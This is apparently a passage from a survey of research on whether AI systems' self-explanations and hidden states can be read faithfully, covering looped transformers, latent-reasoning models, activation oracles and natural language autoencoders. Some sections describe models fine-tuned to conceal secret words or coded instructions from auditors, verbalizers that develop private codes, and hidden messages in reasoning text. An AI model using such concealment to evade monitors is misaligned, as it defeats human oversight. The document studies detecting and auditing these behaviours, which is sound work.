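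The researchers compared Causal Self-Talk with an ordinary decoder, whose report never returned to the agent, and a re-routed decoder without memory resets. To measure correlational faithfulness, they waited until the agent was in the central room and checked how much probability its message assigned to the room it visited next. To measure causal faithfulness, they started each trial by injecting a message giving a random room as the requested duck's location, then checked whether the agent went there. If the message had no effect, the agent would still go to that room about a quarter of the time, since there were four outer rooms.

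With one-hot messages, all the methods had similar correlational faithfulness, which measures only agreement, but the causal test separated them. The ordinary decoder could not affect behaviour, the re-routed decoder scored only slightly above chance, and all three versions of Causal Self-Talk did substantially better. Roy and colleagues trained between five and ten agents with each method, so the result does not depend on a single training run.

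Sentences worked less well. CST-RL still produced the largest gain in causal faithfulness and CST-PD a moderate one, but CST-MR either disrupted the agent's learning of the game or produced messages with little influence. A sentence about one duck can't determine the 512 numbers of a memory that also tracks the other three. Roy and colleagues expect reconstruction to be harder still for memories that are larger or change size. They think the one-hot messages may have done better because those messages cover every duck.

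Another test used the messages to help the agent. The game shuffled the names before every trial, which made the agent's memory useless, and the researchers injected a message with the correct new locations. They compared the agent's reward with its reward under constant shuffling without help and its reward when the names never moved. The injected messages successfully guided agents trained with Causal Self-Talk, and CST-RL again did best.

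### What the injected messages establish

The experimenters had to return the agent's memory to its initial state whenever they injected a message, because they had used only complete resets in training to keep the experiment simple. The causal test therefore shows what the agent does when the message is almost its only information about the ducks. In normal play the memory is intact, and the agent may find the duck from memory without using the message. In this respect the causal test resembles the sufficiency test for highlighted words.

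This is still much better evidence than a decoder's accuracy provides. If an agent behaves the same way from its message alone as it did from its full memory, the message contains the information that behaviour required. CST-PD trains for this match, while CST-RL trains for reward. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that CST-RL's success may depend on the game, where an accurate message about a duck's location also earns the most reward. In a different task, the agent might earn the most reward by responding to a message differently from how it would have acted with its full memory.

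Complete resets also require each message to contain everything that matters for the agent's behaviour. That is feasible when the agent only has to remember which duck is where, but a driving system would need to report the other cars, their speeds, the route and much else. Roy and colleagues propose resetting to more recent states, so that the agent learns to combine a partial message with what it already remembers. This would also provide far more training examples, because an episode of 5,000 steps has 5,000 possible resets to the start but about 12.5 million possible resets from one step to an earlier one.

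The training labels impose another limit. A decoder trained on the ducks' true locations learns to give the best guess that the agent's state supports, which is a reasonable stand-in for the agent's belief. Outside a simulator, such labels may not exist, and it is unknown how accurate the messages would be in situations the labels did not cover. The messages also cover only beliefs about the world. "The gavagai is in the red room" explains why the agent went there only because the instruction already gives its goal. An agent that chose its own goals would also have to report its goals and plans, which Roy and colleagues leave to future work.

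### Answers that have to come from the text

Direct successors to Causal Self-Talk are hard to find, but a method for language models uses a similar principle. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) have a model write a chain of thought about a question, then remove the question so that the model must answer from the chain of thought alone. They remove the question every time, even when people use the trained model, whereas Causal Self-Talk removes the agent's memory only occasionally and only during training.

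Training rewards text that makes the correct answer more probable than it would be with text from the original, untrained model:

R = ln p(answer | new text) − ln p₀(answer | original text)

If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the reward is ln 6, or about 1.8. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 57.1%. A model trained the same way but with the question kept reached 63.3%. Removing the question lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points over five sets of problems, though the drop was 13.2 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

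Viteri and colleagues also deleted or replaced parts of the text. This lowered the probability of the correct continuation more in the restricted models than in those that kept the question, as expected if the restricted models depend more on the text. An unrestricted model may depend little on what it writes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model had to continue from a reasoning step containing an inserted error. The error carried through to the answer in 22% of cases on MMLU and 41% on a harder set of reasoning tasks. A likely reason is also why re-routed reports are ineffective: the model can answer an easy question without the text.

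Removing the question guarantees that the answer comes from the text, but it doesn't show how the model produced the text. The model has the question while it writes, so it could choose an answer for some unstated reason and then write an argument that leads to it. It could also hide information in odd word choices. Viteri and colleagues consider hidden codes unlikely because training penalises text that differs too much from the original model's, and because other language models, even the much weaker GPT-2, could use the same text. They describe their aim as informative text, a weaker requirement than full faithfulness.

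### One reasoning sequence for both the answer and the explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) names three designs for language models that explain their answers. A predict-then-explain model writes its explanation after its answer, an explain-then-predict model writes the explanation first and uses it to answer, and a joint model produces the two side by side. A joint design keeps the model from fitting its explanation to its answer only if the model produces each without access to the other.

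Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, built a joint design in which both outputs depend on a common source. The model receives an input H and writes a short reasoning sequence R. It then receives the command "ANSWER" or "EXPLAIN" in separate runs:

A = LLM(H, R, "ANSWER")

E = LLM(H, R, "EXPLAIN")

The researchers trained five language models to imitate simple classifiers whose correct reasoning was known. One classifier was a decision tree that makes up to seven comparisons on a pair of numbers, such as whether one of them is below 0.56, and then assigns the pair to class 0 or 1. The full explanation lists every comparison, and the reasoning sequence is a compressed version of it. The table gives the range over the five models on 200 test inputs.

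| Measure | Without a reasoning sequence | With a reasoning sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45.0–52.0% | 71.5–87.5% |
| Explanations that end in the correct class | 97.5–99.5% | 71.5–87.5% |
| Answer and explanation give the same class | 43.5–50.5% | 99.5–100% |

Without the reasoning sequence, the explanations nearly always described the tree correctly but gave almost no information about the model's answers, which were no better than a coin toss. With the sequence, the explanations described the tree less accurately but agreed with the model's answers, including the wrong ones. On mortgage applications, an easier task in ordinary English, agreement was between 82.0% and 87.5% without the sequence and 100% with it, and almost all the answers were correct.

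Agreement could arise without a causal link, so Cahlik and colleagues randomly flipped decisions in one model's reasoning sequences. Nearly all the flips changed the explanations and answers accordingly. However, each sequence ends with the final class, so the model could have copied its answer from there and used the earlier decisions only for its explanation. The researchers did not separately report the effects of flipping earlier and final decisions. Their experiment shows that the answer depends on the sequence, but not whether it depends on every step the explanation lists.

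Training may also make a model's explanations match its behaviour without making either an input to the other. *Introspective Coupling* describes language models that learned to explain the predictions of similar models. Their explanations were often more faithful to their own current behaviour than to the behaviour of the models they were trained to explain, provided the explaining and explained models stayed similar enough during training. The explaining model's decisions still don't depend on its explanations, so altering an explanation would not test whether it is faithful.

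### Agents with a map of their own attention

In neuroscience, attention schema theory proposes that the brain controls its attention using a simplified model of that attention. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) tested this idea on a small network that had to catch a falling ball. The ball moves down a 10 × 10 pixel grid filled with random noise. The agent steers a paddle at the bottom and a 3 × 3 spotlight, inside which there is no noise. A second grid showing where the spotlight is serves as the agent's attention schema.

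On each of ten steps, the agent gained half a point if the spotlight covered the ball and lost half a point if it didn't. With the map it scored about 3.5 out of 5, so the spotlight covered the ball on about 8.5 steps. An agent trained without the map scored about 0.4, which corresponds to about 5.4 steps. Blanking the map after training also made performance much worse, so the trained agent depended on it.

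The first grid already showed the spotlight's position, since the spotlight was the only area without noise. The map was therefore partly redundant, like a re-routed report, but the agent used it anyway. A plausible reason is that reading the map is much easier than finding the noise-free area in the grid. A re-routed report doesn't make the agent's task easier, because the agent already has the same information in a form it can use.

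The program draws the map from the spotlight's actual position, so the map is always correct, but the agent has not learned to report anything. Wilterson and Graziano showed that the agent needs the map by blanking it, but they did not test how the agent would respond to a map showing the wrong position. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) gave the agent an extra resource that it could learn to use in any way, instead of a map wired to track the spotlight.

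Other researchers have trained agents to model their own attention. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues used multi-agent tasks to compare several ways of connecting such a model to the attention it describes. In results they call preliminary, agents did best when the model served as a recurrent internal controller. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), agents that learned to predict their own attention developed attention patterns that other agents could classify more easily. Learning to predict its own attention may therefore make an agent's attention simpler to describe, although the observers in this experiment were neural networks, not people.

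## Reading the hidden states of looped transformers

Most looped language models produce no explanation of what they compute between tokens, so researchers have to infer it from their hidden states. They usually look for the intermediate results that a person would write down when solving the same problem. Finding such a result in a hidden state is much easier than showing that the model uses it.

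### The procedure on a two-step sum

Take the sum 2 × 3 + 1. A model that works in steps would compute 6 in an early pass and 7 in a later one. A lens checks this by treating the state after each pass as if it were the last. The logit lens, the most common kind, normalises the state sᵢ and multiplies it by the model's output matrix W, which holds a list of numbers for every word in the vocabulary:

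scores = RMSNorm(sᵢ) W

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving out the normalisation, suppose the state has two numbers and the output matrix holds (1, 0) for "6" and (0, 1) for "7". A state of (3, 1) after the third pass gives "6" a probability of 0.88, and a state of (1, 4) after the eighth pass gives "7" a probability of 0.95. The lens would then show both results in the expected order.

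A lens misses any information the state holds in a form the output layers can't decode. A trained probe is more flexible. Researchers collect states from many sums and train a classifier to predict the intermediate result from them. The classifier may pick up a pattern that the model doesn't use, so they compare it with one trained on shuffled labels or on the states of an untrained model.

Neither method changes what the model does. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of looped transformers on controlled tasks, calls a successful logit-lens reading representational evidence, not causal evidence, and pairs it with interventions. An experimenter can set a state to zero, replace it with random numbers, or transplant a state from another problem. A transplant is most informative when the two problems differ in both steps. Suppose the state comes from 2 × 2 + 5, after the pass in which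 "4" is readable. If the model takes over only the intermediate result, it will finish its own problem and answer 4 + 1 = 5. An answer of 9 would mean that the state also carried the rest of the other problem, and an answer of 7 would mean that the transplant had no effect.

### Limited evidence in Huginn

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such steps in Huginn, run for 16 passes. The researchers gave the model 2,000 sums with three one-digit numbers and told it to write only the answer, so any intermediate step had to stay in its state. It answered 19% correctly. For the main analysis, they kept the 67 sums that it got right and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits.

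The intermediate result and the final answer both climbed Huginn's ranking of likely words quickly in the first few passes, and the final answer generally ranked higher. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result should have climbed first and the final answer later. In most examples, the two swapped ranks around the sixth pass. Lu and colleagues thought the model might be revising its answer at that point, but they left this question for later work.

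The readings also depended on the layer and the lens. Huginn's closing layers normally receive the output of the fourth and last layer in the loop. Lu and colleagues compared the logit lens with a "coda lens", which first runs the state through those closing layers. After the fourth layer, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "clarification". A researcher who used only one lens at one layer could have concluded either that the state was full of numbers or that it held none.

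Extra passes improved Huginn's arithmetic only slightly when it wrote no reasoning. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, compared with at least 24.9% when it wrote out its steps. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of readable steps in its hidden states, though they accept that their lenses may have missed some.

### Where a lens stops working

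Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found a reason to expect such failures. The lens they used allows for what later layers will do to a state. It measures how a small change in the state h at one layer changes the state at a later target layer, and averages this over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(target) / ∂h

The lens multiplies the state by J before decoding it. Since J is an average, the lens helps only where later layers process different texts similarly.

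Wang and Reid tested the lens on a riddle about Italy's currency that describes the country as shaped like a boot without naming it. In Ouro, which runs 48 layers four times, a lens aimed at the final output showed only punctuation in the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards. The states in the second and third loops both represented Italy, but the averaged map from one to the other did not preserve this. Ouro's training rewards correct predictions at the end of every loop. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop turns its result into a form close to output words, which the next loop then encodes again. In Huginn, the lens worked across only about two passes.

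Looping can also undo interventions. In Ouro, researchers had to repeat an edit in every remaining loop because each loop tended to rebuild the original content. Huginn recomputes content from its input on every pass. A single edit that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the edited information.

In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these difficulties by decoding states only at the end of a pass, where the model's output layers normally take them. In eight looped models, they recorded when the most likely word for each token stopped changing. In six of the models, including all four versions of Ouro, it had stopped changing by the end of the first pass for 76% to 89% of the tokens in the answers. In Huginn, this was true of only 33%, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of the 16 passes.

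Many tokens in a written solution are easy to guess, so these averages don't show that the difficult ones need only one pass. But the number of times the leading word changed depended surprisingly little on difficulty, differing by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. The exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where the average rose from 1.3 to 1.7 changes as the numbers grew from one digit to three. For most tokens in most of these models, a lens will show the same word after every pass, so there is no sequence of steps to read.

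### Models trained on worked steps

Results are much more encouraging for models that feed their final hidden state back as the next input instead of looping their layers. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two such methods, Coconut and CODI. CODI trains the unwritten reasoning steps to match a model that writes its reasoning out. They applied each method to GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and a version of Llama (about a billion). Every model took six unwritten steps before answering.

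The researchers first checked whether the models needed the unwritten steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers removed them. Models with the same training did just as well when they answered immediately, even though Coconut's reported advantage on such puzzles had encouraged the idea that it explores many paths at once. Describing what the unwritten steps contained would have explained little about these answers. The models did need at least some of the steps on school mathematics problems, so the rest of the study used only those problems.

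For each unwritten step, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the ten words that the logit lens ranked highest. They then worked backwards from the answer, checking that every number in a known solution appeared before the result calculated from it. One problem was to find the total time spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In Coconut's states, the top-ranked words included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum.

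When the models answered correctly, this search found a complete solution in 93% of cases for Coconut on GPT-2 and in 65% to 71% for the other three models. It found solutions borrowed from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so it does not find a solution in just any list of words. When the search could not take numbers directly from the question, the rates for correctly answered problems fell to 65% for Coconut on GPT-2 and 8% to 17% for the others, whose states mostly held results and not the numbers that went into them. When the models answered wrongly, a correct solution was still readable in 24% to 36% of cases.

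A second method does not require a known solution. It starts with a calculation that could explain the number in a state, such as 10 × 3 for the 30, then changes one of the numbers in the question and checks whether the readout changes to match. If the 10 becomes 12, the 30 should become 36. For Coconut on GPT-2, this confirmed a full chain of steps for 67% of correct answers when every step had to pass three checks, and for 93% when each step had to pass only one. Confirmed chains were up to 62 percentage points less common for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the lack of one could signal that an answer is wrong.

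Because these checks change the question and not the state, they show that the readable numbers follow the calculation, but the answer might still come from something else in the states. Dilgren and Wiegreffe likewise call the evidence from known solutions correlational. They also point out that Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions, which may be why their states resemble such solutions. Huginn's hidden passes had no written steps to match, which may explain part of the contrast with Lu and colleagues' results.

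### Used but unreadable, readable but unused

A model can use information in its hidden state that its own output layers cannot detect. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (Sharma and Vu, 2026) calls this a readout blind spot and demonstrates it with the size of the state. RMSNorm, the normalisation that many models apply before computing word scores, divides a state by the square root of the mean of its squared numbers. The states (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13), so a logit lens gives the same words for both.

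The two states give identical readings now but can give different ones after the next pass. In the models that Sharma and Vu studied, each layer computes an update from the normalised state and adds it to the original one. Suppose the update is (2, −2) in both cases. The small state becomes (5, 2), which points in quite a different direction, while the large one becomes (32, 38), and its direction hardly changes.

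Sharma and Vu trained looped models with 44 million and 129 million parameters to predict the next word after each of four loops. With normalised readouts, the average length of the final state reached 39,207 in the smaller model and 56,051 in the larger. With readouts that preserved information about length, the averages were 44 and 77. The states in the models with normalised readouts had grown so large that further loops barely changed their direction, and predictions were no better after four loops than after one.

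The size itself seems to have held little information. When the researchers reset it after every loop to its value after the first, prediction loss rose by no more than 0.0005 in the models with normalised readouts. They had also removed the normalisation that some models include between loops. Ouro has this normalisation, so the same runaway growth need not occur there, even though size doesn't affect its readout either.

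In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (2026), Lam-Muir reports a similar split in a model with 30 million parameters that answers questions by following up to ten links between invented facts. The intermediate facts were not readable through the output layers at any pass. The final answer appeared suddenly, after one pass for the shortest chains and typically four for the longest. In the pass when it appeared, the gap between the two highest raw word scores typically widened by 5.8 to 8.0 points, far more than in other passes. The state kept moving afterward, but about 96% of the squared movement was a change in size, which does not affect the readout. Someone who tracked only how far the state moved might have mistaken this for further reasoning.

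A second paper from August 2026, Lam-Muir's *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, used probes to look for the final answer, one of 40 possibilities, before the model gave it. With questions written in symbols, a probe identified the right answer 10.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% on an untrained model. With questions in simple English, its accuracy was 5.6%, barely above the 4.8% achievable from answer frequencies alone. Some information about the answer was present early, but Lam-Muir warns that "accessibility is not use" and that only interventions can identify the computation.

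*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports interventions on the hidden states of small recurrent networks that solve puzzles such as mazes. Probes could read features of the solution from these states. But removing the directions the probes relied on had about as little effect as removing random directions, while replacing whole states had a much larger effect. The information a probe finds may be a by-product, or the model may keep other copies of it. In one similar experiment by Wang and Reid, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

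### Zeros, random vectors and transplants

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim that hidden reasoning states serve specific functions. Its system, Switch, uses a language model with 8 billion parameters that writes ordinary reasoning but can produce one marker to start a few unwritten, Coconut-style steps and another to end them. The markers show exactly which states to alter.

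Yang and colleagues tested three ways of altering the state at every unwritten step on a standard set of competition mathematics problems. They also reported results for the problems that Switch normally answered correctly using unwritten steps, where its unaltered accuracy is 100% by definition.

| Treatment of the unwritten steps | Accuracy, all problems | Accuracy, problems normally solved with these steps |
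|---|---|---|
| State replaced by zeros | 42% | 33.3% |
| State replaced by a random vector of the same length | 72% | 90.5% |
| Steps skipped | 70% | 81.0% |

Zeroing the states lowered accuracy on the selected problems by 66.7 percentage points, while replacing them with random vectors lowered it by 9.5, a seventh as much. Yang and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the specific hidden state and cite the small effect of random vectors as support, but that small effect is evidence against their conclusion. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the one it replaces, so it keeps the length of the original state but almost none of its content. If the answers depended on that content, random vectors should have lowered accuracy nearly as much as zeros did.

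Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the zeros themselves. The model never received an all-zero input in training, and such an input can disrupt everything computed after it, much as Hase and colleagues' mask symbol produced arbitrary outputs in a text classifier. The result shows that Switch needs an input of roughly normal size at these positions, but not that the input has to contain reasoning.

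Even the 9.5 points are hard to attribute to content. Switch had solved all the selected problems, so any disturbance could only lower the score, even one that merely changed the written reasoning. Over all problems, accuracy with random vectors was 72%, about the same as the 72.6% that a checkpoint from the same training run scored in normal use. The selected group may also have had only 21 problems, since the three accuracies in the last column are exactly what 7, 19 and 17 correct answers out of 21 would give. In that case, random vectors would have made two answers wrong, and skipping the steps four.

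The experiment could also understate the role of content. When Switch used unwritten steps and answered correctly, it took about seven of them on average and wrote about 1,200 tokens of text, so it could have restated in the text whatever the random vectors had erased. The state does hold information about the problem. In a logit lens reading they describe as qualitative, Yang and colleagues found topical words such as "angle" at the first unwritten step of a trigonometry problem. A state taken from a different problem would be a better control than zeros, because it resembles the states the model normally produces but has the wrong content.

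In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) transplanted the whole series of hidden states from one problem into another in Coconut-style models. This changed only 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%. Even removing all the hidden states changed just 10.7% of answers, so these models mostly answered from the question itself.

Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe the transplants as transferring a reasoning plan. They cite the finding that 48.3% of hidden-state transplants pushed the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30.0% for written text. But tiny random shifts might go in that direction about half the time even if the transplants had no real effect. Small edits designed to favour the correct answer did better, changing 21.5% to 24.1% of answers. These edits show that the hidden states can affect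 the answer, but not that they normally carry the steps towards it, because the researchers chose the direction of each edit based on the answer they wanted.

### An algorithm that researchers could trace

The strongest evidence that a loop computes readable steps and uses them comes from Sesodia and colleagues' October 2026 study of small models that follow links around a ring of 16 numbered points. They trained a linear probe for every layer and every hop, and measured how far its accuracy exceeded that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. In the model with four layers looped eight times, roughly one point became readable per pass. A model with only four passes covered several hops in each. If Huginn also computes several steps per pass, it could compute both parts of a short sum within one pass, and a lens applied once per pass would not show which came first.

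The logit lens results differed slightly from the probe results. In one trained copy of the eight-pass model, stopping the loop after pass t made the model output the point reached after t hops, with a probability that rose from 0.53 at the fourth hop to 1.00 at the seventh. The model gave almost no probability to points it had already passed. A probe could still read each of those points for about two more passes, so old results stayed in the state after the output layers had stopped responding to them.

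Sesodia and colleagues then transplanted states between two prompts that showed the same ring but had different starting points. In one example, the model should walk four hops from point 3 and answer 9. If its state after the second pass is replaced with the state from a walk that began at 0, it should finish that walk and answer 7. In two of three trained copies, all the answers followed the transplanted walk when the swap came after the second pass or later. In the third, all the answers did so only when the swap came after the sixth pass or later. An untrained model gave neither walk's answer.

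This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, since changing the state changed the answer in a predictable way. But the transplanted state might also contain the other walk's starting point or destination, not just its current point. A stricter test took the state from a prompt with a different ring, like the transplant from 2 × 2 + 5. If the model used only the current point, it should have continued from there around its own ring, but only one of five trained copies did. The state clearly drives the rest of the walk, but the results from only one copy support the claim that the readable point is the part that drives it.

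*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reports an even cleaner transplant on a similar task, in which each answer in a series builds on the one before. Ten looped models were trained only on their output after the final loop. The researchers swapped in a state from another run at the eighth loop, when the eighth answer became readable. Every later state and answer then matched the run that supplied the state, in all 237 cases for each model. The early answers had faded by loop 32, so anyone who decoded only the last state would have wrongly concluded that the models never computed them.

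Several features of the ring task made the algorithm traceable. Every hop has one correct result, so the researchers knew what to look for after each pass and could label the states for their probes. The training set contained walks of every length, so the model learned to name each intermediate point as an answer. Each model ran a fixed number of passes and had at most about 26 million parameters, and two prompts could differ only in the starting point. Huginn, which was trained on general text with a varying number of passes, has none of these advantages. Even in the ring models, the logit lens revealed every hop in only one trained copy for each number of passes, while probes worked in most copies. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues, who used lenses but no probes, may have missed steps.

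## Language models trained to describe activations

A verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them in sentences. By contrast, a probe detects only what researchers train it to detect, and a lens gives a list of single words that researchers still have to interpret. Like the generators that justify an image classifier's decisions, a verbalizer writes fluently whether or not its sentences are true.

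### Asking questions about activations

Pan and colleagues introduced the task in 2024 under the name LatentQA. They trained a language model on activations paired with questions and answers about them. Most of the questions and answers were about a model's system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models, which they call oracles, on many more kinds of question and tested them on problems unlike any in the training data.

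An oracle is a copy of the model under inspection (the target model) with a small set of additional trained parameters. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each target activation vᵢ to the oracle's own activation hᵢ at the matching placeholder:

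h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes v as long as h, so activations from any layer are added at a size the oracle can process. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). A v of (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives no information about the original activation's length.

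The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some ask about a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, using activations from the conversation that followed. Others are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true. The rest ask the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations, which requires no labels. The right answer always comes from the text or its label, so the researchers don't need to know what the activations mean.

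The most demanding tests concern information that appears nowhere in the text. In one, 20 copies of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters had each learned to give clues to a secret word without writing it. Given activations from such a model, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. In another, a model followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles did at least as well as the best earlier method of any kind. They had never trained on activations from models fine-tuned in this way, so the results are good evidence that they can extract more than the input text. But the oracle was wrong about the secret word most of the time, and its wrong answers read just like its right ones.

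### Confidence and blind spots

An auditor could cope with frequent errors if the oracle's confidence showed which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech tested this in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (May 2026), using four oracles that were right on 17% to 65% of the samples in the secret-word task. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

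Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. One oracle gave a confidence rating of 100 both when it correctly answered "blue" and when it gave a wrong word for the same model. Over all samples, its average rating was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A better measure was how often the most common answer appeared when the same question was asked 20 times with some randomness. This was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

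Accuracy was highest when the researchers supplied the 20 possible words and compared the probabilities the oracle gave each. This more than doubled accuracy for some oracles, because in free text an oracle can produce a generic word such as "secret" instead of the right one. But an auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding has no such list.

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle did worse when it was trained on activations from the model under audit. They fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, each to hide one of five words, then trained an oracle on each copy. In the clearest condition, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35% for those trained on a model hiding the same word.

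A probe could still find the word in the activations of the oracle that failed to name it, so the information was lost when the oracle turned its activations into an answer. This probably happened because the hidden word was present throughout training but the training questions were about other things, so ignoring it did not make the oracle's answers worse. The differences were smaller for target models trained to refuse questions about the word. Even so, an oracle's failure to mention something is poor evidence that the target model does not represent it.

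### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need questions with known answers. In May 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that does not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the target model together. The verbalizer AV receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The reconstructor AR receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

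L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Ordinary regression trains the reconstructor. The verbalizer's choice of words is not differentiable, so it learns by reinforcement, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as its reward. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the trained pair's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

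The loss does not require readable English, and in early experiments some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to read a passage and list what a model would be "thinking about" at the point where the passage ends. The verbalizer starts by imitating an outsider's guess at the target's processing, much as earlier generators imitated people's reasons. A penalty then keeps its writing close to the style of the summaries. Training on the summaries gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

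An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect and then find training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

They also tested whether the descriptions have a causal connection to behaviour. While the model was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's state:

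Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

At sufficient strength, the edit stopped the model from rhyming with "rabbit", and about half of its completions followed the edit. The researchers accept that the vector might simply have promoted the word "mouse", but a second experiment rules out that explanation. They instructed the model to give an odd number but hinted that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, although the edit mentioned no new number.

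Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the second result also has a weaker reading. The added vector may have worked like a sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but would not establish the original paper's suggestion that the state is the model's belief about rewards.

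### Why good reconstruction does not make a description true

Šekrst and Geld mainly argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, which a false description can also do. For example, a verbalizer could write "red bill" whenever a bird classifier's state represented wet sand, and "wet sand" whenever it represented a red bill. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the same code and rebuild every activation perfectly, but a human reader would be wrong every time.

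Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, turns this into a proof. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts. If the verbalizer's output passes through σ and the reconstructor first reverses it, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

where ∘ means that one function's output goes into the next. The reconstruction score depends only on the right-hand side, so it is the same for every relabelling, including those that make every sentence false. No score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a description is true in ordinary English.

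The proof does not show whether training produces such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This suggests that their verbalizers mostly use words in the normal way. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, however, Dingeto (2026) found private codes in all five runs with standard training, using small artificial systems where the true content of every activation was known. A separately trained reconstructor made much less use of the false wording than the original did, but it still used the true claims.

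Dingeto tested a released verbalizer for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by changing 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, to false alternatives. Only about 2% of the changes made reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses information that is known to be present. But the reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when content words were hidden, so it seems to depend on the general subject of the text and hardly at all on details. Training of this kind therefore puts little pressure on the verbalizer to correct a wrong name or date.

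### How often the descriptions are wrong

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text up to the point where the activation was taken. They also had a language model answer questions about the text using only the descriptions, such as what its topic was or whether it mentioned a certain name. The table shows the results for the four verbalizers that Anthropic released.

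| Target model | Questions answered correctly from the description | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Share of the description these claims take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A description can thus be informative even when most of its claims are unsupported. One source text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said the passage was about someone's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. An unsupported claim can still be true of the model, since a state can contain something the text doesn't mention, but invented names like these are plainly errors.

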